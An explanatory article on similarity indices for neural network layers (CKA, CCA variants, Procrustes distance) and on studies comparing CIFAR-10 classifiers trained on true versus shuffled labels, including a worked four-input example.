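# Comparing Memorising and Generalising Neural Networks with CKA and Related Similarity Measures

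## Memorising and generalising networks, and how their layers are compared

A similarity index for neural networks measures how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is one widely used index. Others use canonical correlation analysis (CCA) or the distance that remains after rotating one layer to match the other as closely as possible. Researchers have applied these indices to networks that memorise and networks that generalise. Two networks can share an architecture, a size and a perfect score on their training data even though one has learned a real task and the other has memorised randomly assigned labels. Only the first makes useful predictions on new data. Researchers hope an index will show whether the two also differ internally, and from which layer upwards.

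A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives from below and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that sets negative values to zero. The result is the unit's activation for that network input. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs of the top layer, one per class, match the labels of the training examples. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small filters at every position of an image, so each filter produces a grid of activations instead of a single number. This design builds in the assumption, absent from an MLP, that a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting in the others.

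### Fitting shuffled labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on the true labels and then again on a copy of the data with random labels. Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They redrew each training image's label with probability $p$, called the corruption degree, choosing uniformly from the ten classes, and kept the resulting labels fixed throughout training. A redrawn label can match the true class by chance, so a share of about $1-0.9p$ of the labels stays correct, or roughly one in ten at $p=1$. The images, architecture and optimiser settings stayed the same.

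The table gives the percentage of correct answers at $p=0$ and $p=1$ for networks trained without weight decay, data augmentation or any other explicit regularisation. Inception and AlexNet are CNNs, used here in small versions.

| Network | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
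| Small AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers of 512 units | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 512 units | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Every network fitted the random labels almost perfectly but performed at chance on the test images. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger CNN reached 95.20% accuracy on random training labels and 0.11% on test images. When only some of the labels were random, the CIFAR-10 networks still fitted the whole training set, but their test error rose steadily towards 90% as the proportion of random labels grew. A network trained on partly random labels therefore learns the remaining signal and memorises the other examples individually, so networks can memorise to different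 degrees.

In the table, the MLPs trained with true labels classify about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while the CNNs classify between 76% and 86% correctly. The "generalising" MLPs generalise much less than the generalising CNNs, so a difference in inner similarity between the two families may reflect that gap as well as the architecture.

The result was a problem for learning theory because it makes some bounds on test error uninformative. These bounds depend on Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of a model class's flexibility, which expresses how well the class can fit random labels. For these networks it is close to its maximum. A decade later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) asks again how a perfect fit to the training data can be harmless, and argues that if the effective model class were simple, training error on random labels would have been high.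 The same architecture and optimiser can produce both memorising and generalising networks, so flexibility alone cannot explain the difference. The difference lies in the weights that training found, and so in what the layers compute with them.

Fitting random labels is called memorising because a random label has no relation to its image. There is no rule to discover, so a network that gets the label right must have stored something specific to that example. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) treats this as true by definition. Its networks learned from one fixed random permutation of the labels, which is similar to redrawing the labels at random but keeps the number of images per class unchanged. The term "shuffled labels" covers both procedures.

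The term "memorisation" can be misleading. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) do not define it formally, but use it for the behaviour of networks trained on noise. Their example of brute-force memorisation is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the training examples and looks up the closest ones. All examples should be about equally hard for such a method. They trained an MLP for a single pass over the data from each of 100 random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it classified many examples consistently right or consistently wrong, a sign that it was learning patterns that some examples fit better than others. When noise replaced the images, the variation between examples was about what chance would produce. With random labels on real images, the variation was smaller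 than with real data but larger than chance, which suggests that even these networks made some use of shared patterns.

A memorising network is thus defined by its training history and its pattern of success and failure, and it need not work like a lookup table inside. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, describes the mechanism of memorisation as still unclear. One theory it lists, by Feldman, is that a learner has to memorise rare examples to come close to the best possible generalisation, which would mean that generalising networks memorise too.

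### Outputs, arrangement and mechanism

Two networks can be similar in their outputs, in the way their layers arrange the inputs, or in their mechanism, and it is easy to mistake results about one kind of similarity for results about another.

Functional similarity is agreement in outputs, measured for example by the share of images to which both networks assign the same class. It depends on which images are used. Two networks that have fully memorised the same shuffled labels agree on every training image but need not agree on new ones. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn in their survey of such measures, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that high agreement may only mean that the inputs were easy.

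Representational similarity is similarity between inner layers. A layer turns each input into a list of activations, which we can picture as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Two layers are representationally similar if inputs that lie close together in one space also lie close together in the other. CKA and related measures capture only this kind of similarity.

A network's mechanism consists of the intermediate quantities it computes and the way later layers use them to produce the output. Suppose one network distinguishes ships from lorries by their outlines and another by the colour of the background. If every ship in the sample is on blue water and every lorry is on grey road, the two networks can give the same answers and even arrange the images in the same way. Only an experiment that separates the cues, such as pasting a ship onto a road, would show the difference. Tests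 that act on a network, such as stitching the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another, reveal more about mechanism than tests that record activations.

Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks differ in their outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. However, two networks can also give the same outputs from dissimilar layers. A high similarity score between layers is also weak evidence of similar outputs, because the index may ignore the differences that affect them. They conclude that scores for outputs and scores for layers cannot generally be expected to correlate. A memorising and a generalising network give different outputs on the training images because they learned different labels for them. The two networks must therefore differ somewhere, but the difference could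 arise early, late or only in the final classification layer.

### From an activation matrix to correlations

All the indices are computed from activation matrices. For a layer with $p_1$ units, the activation matrix $X$ contains the units' activations on $n$ inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. A second layer, from the same network or another, gives a matrix $Y$ with $p_2$ columns, whose rows correspond to the same $n$ inputs in the same order. The widths $p_1$ and $p_2$ may differ, and for convenience we assume $p_1 \le p_2$.

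Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers, so researchers must choose how to arrange these grids in the table. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) describe two options in *SVCCA*. The first is to flatten the layer, so that each filter at each position becomes its own column. The second is to treat every position as a further row, which makes sense only when both tables come from the same layer of the same architecture. Morcos and colleagues instead averaged each filter's output over all positions. Unlike flattening, averaging discards where in the image a pattern occurred, so scores computed with the two methods may not be comparable, even for the same pair of CNNs.

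The order of units in a layer is arbitrary, as *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (2022) notes, so unit 17 in one network has no particular relation to unit 17 in another. Subtracting $Y$ from $X$ entry by entry would therefore be useless even where the widths match. An index has to compare something that doesn't change when the units are reordered.

The usual preparation is to centre each matrix by subtracting from each column its mean over the inputs. This is the same as multiplying by $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T}$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, give a small example in which centring corrects the score. Half of the points are at $(-1,0)$ with label $-1$, half are at $(1,0)$ with label $+1$, and the similarity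 of two points is their inner product plus 1. The points separate the classes perfectly, so the alignment between points and labels should be 1. The added constant lowers it to about 0.71, and centring restores it to 1. From here on, $X$ and $Y$ stand for centred matrices.

**CCA** looks for combinations of units. It picks weights $w$ for the units of one layer and $w'$ for those of the other so that the combined responses $Xw$ and $Yw'$ correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. That maximum is the first canonical correlation $\rho_1$. The search then repeats under the condition that each new combination be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from its own layer:

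$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,w'_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\ Yw'_i), \qquad Xw_i \perp Xw_j,\quad Yw'_i \perp Yw'_j \ \text{ for } j<i .$$

The simplest summary is the mean $\bar\rho = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_i \rho_i$. Some authors average the squares instead, which gives $\|Q_Y^{\mathsf T}Q_X\|_F^2/p_1$, where the columns of $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are orthonormal bases for the columns of $X$ and $Y$ and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Raghu and colleagues treat each unit as a vector of $n$ responses and a layer as the subspace that its units span. If two layers of equal width span the same subspace, every $\rho_i$ is 1, even if their individual units respond differently.

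Plain CCA weights every direction in that subspace equally, including directions in which the layer hardly varies. **SVCCA** (singular vector CCA) prunes these low-variance directions first. It uses a singular value decomposition to rank a layer's directions by how much variance they explain, and keeps enough of the top ones to account for 99% of the total. It then runs CCA on the remaining directions and averages the correlations. The evidence for pruning came from a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, in which 25 of the directions that SVCCA ranked highest gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 dimensions of a fully connected layer.

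**PWCCA** (projection-weighted CCA) keeps all directions and weights them. Morcos and colleagues noticed that many canonical correlations between a layer in mid-training and the finished layer went on changing long after the network's performance had settled, and they took the unsettled directions for noise. Let $h_i = Xw_i$ be the $i$-th combined response, scaled to unit length, and $x_j$ the $j$-th column of $X$. Then

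$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle| ,$$

so a direction counts for more if it accounts for more of the layer's output. In a synthetic test in which two sets of responses shared a fixed signal and differed in their noise, the plain mean underestimated the shared part as the noise dimensions multiplied. SVCCA did better, and the weighted mean stayed nearly steady. The weights come from $X$ alone, which means that swapping the two layers can change the score.

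A simpler related measure uses linear regression to predict each column of $X$ from the columns of $Y$ and takes the share of variance explained, $R^2_{\mathrm{LR}} = \|Q_Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2/\|X\|_F^2$. This value, too, depends on whether $X$ is predicted from $Y$ or $Y$ from $X$.

### From pairs of inputs to CKA

The indices so far match units with units. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, start from pairs of inputs instead, as neuroscientists had long done to compare brain areas and species. The Gram matrix $K = XX^{\mathsf T}$ is an $n\times n$ table whose entry $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of the activations for inputs $i$ and $j$. It is large and positive when the layer represents the two inputs alike and negative when it places them on opposite sides of the mean. Its size depends only on the number of inputs, so layers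 of any width become comparable. With $L = YY^{\mathsf T}$ for the other layer, one multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up. A short identity shows what the sum means:

$$\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij} = \mathrm{tr}(XX^{\mathsf T}YY^{\mathsf T}) = \|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2 .$$

The agreement between two layers' arrangements of the inputs equals the sum of squared inner products between every unit of one layer and every unit of the other.

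Dividing by $(n-1)^2$ gives the linear case of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, **HSIC**, which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005 as a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. In general form

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH),$$

where $K$ and $L$ may come from any kernel, that is, any function that scores the similarity of two inputs and behaves like an inner product. HSIC grows when the activations grow. **CKA** removes that dependence by normalising. One computes the HSIC of each layer with itself, takes the square root of the product of these two values, and divides $\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)$ by the result. With inner products as the kernel this becomes

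$$\text{linear CKA} = \frac{\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F}.$$

CKA lies between 0 and 1. Cortes and colleagues prove this for centred alignment, an older name for the same quantity. The ratio is at most 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and it cannot be negative because its numerator, the sum of the entrywise products of two Gram matrices, equals a sum of squares. Statisticians already knew the linear version in 1976 as the RV coefficient.

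How CKA differs from CCA becomes visible when one breaks each layer into its principal directions. Let $\mathbf u^X_i$ be the $i$-th such direction over the inputs and $\lambda^X_i$ the amount of variance along it, and likewise for $Y$. Write $o_{ij}$ for the overlap of two directions, the square of their inner product. The squared form of CCA adds up the overlaps without weights and divides by $p_1$. Linear CKA is the weighted sum

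$$\sum_{i,j} s_i\,t_j\,o_{ij}, \qquad s_i = \frac{\lambda^X_i}{\|\lambda^X\|},\quad t_j = \frac{\lambda^Y_j}{\|\lambda^Y\|},$$

where $\|\lambda^X\|$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared $\lambda^X_i$, and likewise for $Y$. An overlap thus counts in proportion to the variance on both sides. Two layers that share their few strongest directions can score close to 1, whatever happens in the rest.

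The RBF version replaces the inner product with $\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ in the layer. A small bandwidth $\sigma$ emphasises close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance and found results close to those of linear CKA in most experiments, so "CKA" on its own usually means linear CKA.

Small samples inflate the ordinary CKA estimate. Its numerator is a sum of squares, so accidental correlations between unrelated layers add up rather than cancel. The effect is drastic when there are far more units than inputs. The Gram matrices of two layers of independent random numbers then both approach a multiple of the identity, so CKA approaches 1 even though the layers are unrelated. Debiased CKA replaces the usual estimate of HSIC with one that Song and colleagues published in 2007, which averages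 zero for unrelated representations at any sample size. Without this correction, the absolute CKA values of wide convolutional layers compared on a few hundred images mean little.

### Distance after the best rotation

The **Procrustes distance** goes back to comparing activations directly, after lining up the two spaces. It is the distance left over when the best rotation or reflection $Q$ has carried one activation matrix as near as possible to the other:

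$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^{\mathsf T}Q=I}\|XQ-Y\|_F = \left(\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^{\mathsf T}Y\|_*\right)^{1/2}.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. The formula on the right also works for layers of unequal width. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first scale each matrix to $\|X\|_F=1$ and report the squared distance, which then ranges from 0 for identical arrangements to 2. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) describes an alternative, the angle between the two matrices after alignment, which does not depend on their overall size.

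Procrustes distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so two layers that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. CKA in its usual form does not guarantee this. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) places Procrustes distance in a family of distances, each of which measures the difference that remains between two layers after minimising over a chosen set of transformations. The strictest member allows only reorderings of units. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that, for suitably normalised layers, the Procrustes distance constrains the average difference between what decoders read out of them.

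### What each invariance discards

An index is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to a layer leaves the score unchanged. Choosing such an index means treating the changes the transformation makes as irrelevant.

| Index | Rotation or reflection | Overall scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if the retained subspace stays the same |
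| PWCCA | no | yes | no |
| Linear regression of $X$ on $Y$ | yes | yes | for $Y$ only |
| Linear HSIC | yes | no | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no |
| RBF CKA | yes | yes, if $\sigma$ follows the median distance | no |
| Procrustes distance | yes | only after normalising | no |

A similarity measure that is invariant to rotation ignores which units encode which features. A rotation preserves all distances and angles between inputs but can spread a feature from one unit over many. This invariance is useful for most comparisons because reordering the units is a special case of rotation. However, it loses information when single units carry meaning, as in Klabunde and colleagues' example of word representations in which one axis runs from "dark" to "bright". PWCCA is not invariant to rotation because its weights add up absolute values unit by unit, and those sums change when the axes of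 $X$ rotate.

Overall scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number. An index invariant to this scaling depends on the proportions between activations but not on their overall size.

An invertible linear map can also stretch one direction a hundredfold and shrink another, as long as it flattens none completely. Such a map doesn't change CCA's result, so CCA doesn't reflect how strongly a layer expresses each feature, only which features can be recovered by linear combination. Raghu and colleagues argue for this invariance on the grounds that adjusting the weights of a following fully connected layer could undo any such map, leaving the output unchanged.

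Kornblith and colleagues object to this invariance on two grounds. First, training is sensitive to scale, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions of greatest variance, and networks from different random starts develop similar high-variance directions. The strength of a feature is therefore a regular product of learning, and the comparison should take it into account. Second, once a layer has as many independent units as there are inputs, its columns span every possible pattern of responses to those inputs. They prove that an index with this invariance returns the same value for any two such layers, whatever the layers have learned. Layers this wide are common in CNNs. For example, a flattened layer with 200 filters on a 28-by-28 grid has 156,800 columns, more than three times the number of CIFAR-10 training images.

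The theorem is decisive where it applies, but the disagreement about scale is harder to settle because one side considers what a following layer could do with the activations, while the other considers how training tends to shape them. Kornblith and colleagues proposed judging an index by how accurately it matches corresponding layers of networks trained from different random initialisations, and the indices differ widely on that test. All of them remain in use, and *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) presents PWCCA, Procrustes and linear CKA side by side.

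### Four inputs by hand

A small example compares a two-unit layer from a generalising network with one from a memorising network on four inputs. Let the true classes be $u=(1,1,-1,-1)$ and the shuffled labels $v=(1,-1,1,-1)$. The generalising layer is $X=[2u,\,v]$, where one unit follows the true class with strength 2 and the other follows the shuffled label with strength 1. The memorising layer is $Y=[u,\,2v]$, with the strengths reversed.

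| Input | True class | Shuffled label | Generalising layer | Memorising layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| B | 1 | −1 | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| C | −1 | 1 | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| D | −1 | −1 | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) |

The columns already have mean zero. The vectors $u$ and $v$ have squared length 4, and their inner product is $1-1-1+1=0$, so they are uncorrelated.

For CCA, the column $2u$ in the generalising layer is a multiple of the column $u$ in the memorising layer, so their correlation is 1. The same is true for $v$. Mean CCA is therefore 1, and so is PWCCA, since any weighted average of ones is one. SVCCA is also 1 at its usual 99% variance threshold, which keeps both features because the stronger one accounts for only 80% of the variance in each layer. With a 75% threshold, pruning leaves only $u$ in one layer and only $v$ in the other, and SVCCA drops to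 0.

For linear CKA the products between columns are

$$X^{\mathsf T}Y=\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^{\mathsf T}X=\begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^{\mathsf T}Y=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&16\end{pmatrix}.$$

The numerator is $8^2+8^2=128$. Each factor of the denominator is $\sqrt{16^2+4^2}=\sqrt{272}$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{128}{272}=\frac{8}{17}\approx 0.47 .$$

The Gram matrices give the same value and show why. Their rows for input A are $(5,3,-3,-5)$ in the generalising layer and $(5,-3,3,-5)$ in the memorising layer. The generalising layer places A at distance 2 from B, its classmate, and at distance 4 from C. The memorising layer places A at distance 2 from C, with which it shares a shuffled label, and at distance 4 from B. Both layers contain the same two features but weight them differently, which lowers CKA but does not affect CCA.

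With strengths $a$ and 1 instead of 2 and 1, the same steps give $\mathrm{CKA}=2a^2/(a^4+1)$. At $a=1$ the layers coincide and the score is 1. The score falls to 0.22 at $a=3$ and 0.02 at $a=10$, while the canonical correlations stay at 1. The normalised Procrustes distance changes more gradually. At $a=2$, the singular values of $X^{\mathsf T}Y$ add up to 16 and each layer has a total squared length of 20, so the squared distance is $2-2\cdot\frac{16}{20}=0.4$ on a scale from 0 to 2. RBF CKA depends on the bandwidth. At $a=2$ it is 0.48, close to the linear value, when $\sigma$ equals the median distance, and 0.73 when $\sigma$ is 0.4 times the median.

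Layers with identical content can thus have a low CKA. CKA can also be high when one layer lacks a feature that the other has. For example, linear CKA between the generalising layer $[2u,\,v]$ and a layer whose single unit is $2u$, which has lost the shuffled labels, is $256/(16\sqrt{272})\approx 0.97$. This is far higher than the CKA between the generalising layer and the layer that keeps both features at different strengths. Ranking the two layers by how well a probe (a simple classifier fitted to the activations) recovers $v$ would reverse the order.

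The example also shows that these scores do not measure mechanism, meaning how a network computes its output from its features. If an output unit attached to the layer $[2u,\,v]$ has weight one half on the column $2u$ and zero on $v$, the network returns the true classes. With weight zero on $2u$ and one on $v$, it returns the shuffled labels. Both networks have the same activation matrix, so CKA and every canonical correlation are 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0, even though the two outputs depend on different columns.

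## The 2018 experiment on convolutional networks trained with true and shuffled labels

In 2018 Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA, the index they had just devised, to compare memorising and generalising networks layer by layer. They wanted to know whether networks that start from different random weights end up with similar layers, and whether the answer depends on the labels. Networks that learn the true classes of the same images might develop much the same features, while networks that learn shuffled labels might have less in common because those labels have no common pattern to find.

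### Two groups of five networks

The experiment trained ten CNNs with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, five with the true labels and five with shuffled labels. All five memorising networks received the same shuffle, so they had to learn the same labels from different random initialisations. Both groups trained until their error on the training images was close to zero.

Each network had 11 convolutional layers, with 64 filters in the first and 512 in each of the last three. A final softmax layer produced ten class probabilities. For the main comparison, Morcos and colleagues recorded activations on the training images and averaged each filter's output over all image positions. They removed low-variance directions, much as SVCCA does, and then applied the projection weights. The reported distance is $1-\rho_{\mathrm{PW}}$, so lower values mean more similar layers.

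With five networks in each group, there are ten pairs within each group and 25 pairs of one generalising and one memorising network. The error bars show the spread over these pairs. Since each network appears in many pairs, the bars probably understate how much the averages would change with ten new networks or another shuffle of the labels.

### The result, layer by layer

In the early layers, all three kinds of pair were about equally far apart. In the later layers, the generalising networks were clearly closer to one another than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks were as far from one another as they were from the generalising networks, so PWCCA detected no added similarity from learning the same 50,000 shuffled labels. Distances between the generalising networks were also well above zero in these layers, so true labels did not lead to a single internal solution either.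 At the softmax layer, the networks within each group gave nearly identical outputs on the training images.

Morcos and colleagues attribute the similarity of the early layers to simple detectors, such as edge detectors, being useful for any labelling. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) gives a more exact reason. It proves that, for Gaussian inputs and random labels, the first-layer weights come to vary along the principal components of the data, provided the starting weights favour no direction. The proof uses symmetry, since only the data can single out a direction when the starting weights, random labels and gradient descent do not. In experiments on CIFAR-10, first-layer filters showed the same alignment with small image patches under both random and true labels. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels carries almost no information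 about the class of the whole image, so the labels have little influence at this stage. Much of the early similarity may therefore come from the images rather than from a shared way of solving the task.

Cosine and Euclidean distance, which do not first align the two layers, showed no difference between the groups. Unweighted CCA and SVCCA showed the same broad pattern as PWCCA but gave larger distances in the early layers. PWCCA also showed generalising networks becoming more similar again in the last two layers, which unweighted CCA did not. The main result therefore does not depend on the projection weights, but it was found only with measures from the CCA family.

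### Why the outputs agree on training images only

With a training loss near zero, each network puts almost all its probability on the training label, so networks trained on the same labels must give almost the same outputs on the training images. The small distance at this layer therefore follows from successful training and is not evidence that the networks share a mechanism.

Morcos and colleagues found that only the generalising networks had similar softmax outputs on the test images. Shuffled labels contain no rule that would carry over to a test image, so each memorising network's most probable class for that image depends on its own random initialisation.

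The agreement among generalising networks also has a simple explanation, since networks that are usually right must usually agree. If two networks each classify 83.73% of the test images correctly, the accuracy of one CNN discussed below, each is wrong on 16.27%. Both are therefore right, and so agree, on at least 67.46% of the images. Two networks that pick one of ten classes independently and at random agree on about 10%.

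Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, studied the disagreement with larger groups, training 20 CNNs on the true CIFAR-10 labels and 20 on the same random labelling. During training, the memorising networks became more confident on test images while disagreeing more with one another. This counts against the idea that memorising networks all give a new image the label of the closest training image under a shared measure of closeness, since such networks would agree on test images.

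The disagreement was nevertheless smaller than Attri and Guth calculated for 20 equally confident networks whose favoured classes are independent. When random pixels replaced the images, test disagreement came close to this reference curve. Natural images may therefore lead even memorising networks to favour some of the same classes. This evidence is tentative because the curve assumes equal confidence, and uneven confidence could also produce a gap. Attri and Guth also report, from experiments they do not show, that the predicted class of a test image is uniformly distributed over random starts, which would mean that the networks share few, if any, preferences.

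### Comparing outputs on generated images

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, asked a similar question without comparing hidden layers. They trained four CNNs on CIFAR-10 with true labels and four with random labels. Each set had two VGG11s with different random initialisations, one VGG13 and one ResNet32. VGG networks are plain stacks of layers, while ResNets also have connections that skip layers. All eight networks reached 100% training accuracy. On test images, a VGG11 trained with true labels reached 83.73% accuracy, and one trained with random labels reached about 10%.

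The method looks for images that one network assigns strongly to a class and then checks how a second network classifies them. Changing pixels freely to raise a class score tends to produce images unlike any photograph, on which a second network might behave unpredictably even if it had learned the same task. Gu and Tresp therefore restricted the search with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which they had trained on the CIFAR-10 images. Its generator $G$ turns a list $z$ of 100 numbers into an image. For each class $j$, they adjusted $z$ by gradient ascent to raise the first network's output for that class:

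$$z^{j*}=\arg\max_z f^1_j(G(z)),\qquad x^{j*}=G(z^{j*}).$$

They repeated the search from 100 random starting points per class, with 1,000 steps each. They then gave the images to both networks and compared the two lists of class probabilities:

$$\mathrm{Dist}(f^1,f^2)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(f^1(x^{j*})\,\|\,f^2(x^{j*})\right),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

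Here $C$ is the number of classes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two lists are identical, and it is large when the second network gives a very low probability to a class to which the first gives a high one. Suppose the first network gives one class a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine 0.01. If the second network gives every class 0.1, the divergence is about 1.80. If it instead gives 0.91 to a different class and 0.01 to each of the rest, the divergence is about 4.06. The divergence therefore reflects confidence as well as disagreement, which matters here because memorising networks can be confidently wrong in different ways.

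With one of the VGG11 networks as $f^1$, the distances to the other three networks were very low after training on true labels and high after training on random labels. Among the memorising networks, even the second copy of VGG11 was far from the first. Adding weight decay or data augmentation to the training on random labels did not change this. Gu and Tresp also trained networks on partly random labels, and the learned functions grew gradually further apart as the share of random labels increased. This is consistent with their view that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise the rest.

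Gu and Tresp summarise their findings as one way to learn and "N ways to Memorize". Their experiment cannot fully support the claim that there is one way to learn, because networks with similar outputs can have different hidden layers. Morcos and colleagues had already compared the eighth layers of 200 CNNs that had the same architecture and were trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, but differed in random initialisation and learning rate. The networks fell into five clusters that largely matched their learning rates, even though all had similar training loss.

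The second half largely repeats the test-image result with other inputs. Generated images are not in the training set, so the shuffled labels do not determine how a memorising network should classify them. But the agreement across VGG11, VGG13 and ResNet32 shows that the result for true labels isn't specific to one CNN design.

### Removing units

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated networks by setting units to zero, a few at a time and in random order, and measured how fast accuracy fell. They reasoned that a memorising network should use more of its capacity because it has to store more information than one that exploits regularities in the data. Random ablation would then be more likely to remove something the network needs.

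They trained three kinds of network on data with different shares of shuffled labels: an MLP with two hidden layers on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the 11-layer CNN on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. In the MLP, they removed units from both hidden layers. In the two convolutional networks, they removed whole filters from only the last three layers. They measured accuracy on the training data, which was close to 100% for every network before they removed anything.

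Networks trained with shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner in all three cases, although the curves did not always follow the order of the corruption levels. The researchers also added random noise to all units in the MLP and the CIFAR-10 network, and this harmed the networks trained with shuffled labels more. Among the 200 CNNs trained only on true labels, the five that generalised best also withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

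Dropout silences a random fraction of a network's units at each training step. MLPs trained with dropout tolerated the removal of about that fraction of units, whether their labels were true or shuffled. Beyond that fraction, accuracy fell much faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues suggest that a memorising network can store just enough copies of its information to survive dropout.

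Ablation acts on the network itself, but it shows how sensitive the network is to damage, not how it computes its answers. Memorising networks might be more sensitive because they use more directions, as the researchers propose, or because they separate the classes by narrower margins, so that a disturbance of the same size changes more answers. The tests also did not match directions between networks, so they cannot show whether two memorising networks depend on the same ones.

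### Different strategies or looser constraints

Morcos and colleagues conclude that each memorising network "memorizes the training data using a different strategy". A different "strategy" could mean a different procedure or the same procedure with different details, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. For example, two computer programs could store the same table of names and numbers using a hash function, a rule that scrambles each name into a storage address, but with different random constants. They would return the same number for every stored name, but arrange their memory differently and respond differently to unknown names. Comparing their contents and outputs would give a result much like the 2018 one, even though their mechanism is the same at any useful level of description.

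The result could arise without any difference in procedure if shuffled labels constrain the solution less than true labels do. On this account, many sets of weights can fit the shuffled labels, and each random start leads to one of them. True labels go with visible features, so many images push the weights in the same direction during training. Gu and Tresp argue that with random labels these pushes partly cancel at first, because similar images have different labels. In their experiments with ten random starts, training on true labels followed similar paths each time, while training on random labels began with a slow phase and then took clearly different paths. Morcos and colleagues themselves remark that generalising networks are more constrained and should be expected to be more similar.

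PWCCA may also have missed structure that the memorising networks shared. All five must share something, since each has to tell the ten shuffled classes apart before the softmax. Separating ten classes linearly takes at most nine directions, and the last convolutional layer has 512 filters. In an unweighted average over 512 directions, nine perfect matches would make up less than 2% of the terms. Dropping weak directions and giving strong ones more weight can raise that share, but averaging over image positions may erase label information that depends on where a feature occurs. The equal distances within the memorising group and between the groups are therefore compatible with the memorising networks sharing a small but important part of their structure.

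Later work gives further reason for caution about PWCCA. Kornblith and colleagues found in 2019 that it matched corresponding layers of identically built CNNs in only 11.1% of cases. Memorising networks can also retain recoverable information about the true labels, which *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) calls "latent generalization". This would be another thing they have in common.

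An index based on neighbours instead of correlations gives a different result for partly shuffled labels. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, took each input's nearest neighbour in one layer and checked how near it was in another, relative to all other inputs. The resulting score, the Information Imbalance, is near 0 if neighbours in the first layer are also neighbours in the second, and near 1 if the layers are unrelated. In very wide networks with moderate label noise, the hidden layers of networks from different random starts predicted each other's neighbours almost perfectly, but the outputs just before the softmax did not, and the mismatch grew with the noise. As width increased, the hidden layers of networks trained with and without noise also came to predict each other's neighbours.

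This does not overturn the 2018 result, because most labels are still correct under moderate noise. Great width alone may also produce the agreement. Umar and colleagues found that layers with random, untrained weights and layers trained on clean MNIST labels become predictable from each other as the networks and the training set grow. They compared layers trained on fully random labels only with untrained layers, not with those of a second memorising network. Their work still shows that the depth at which label noise seems to matter can depend on the similarity index, the network width and the share of shuffled labels.

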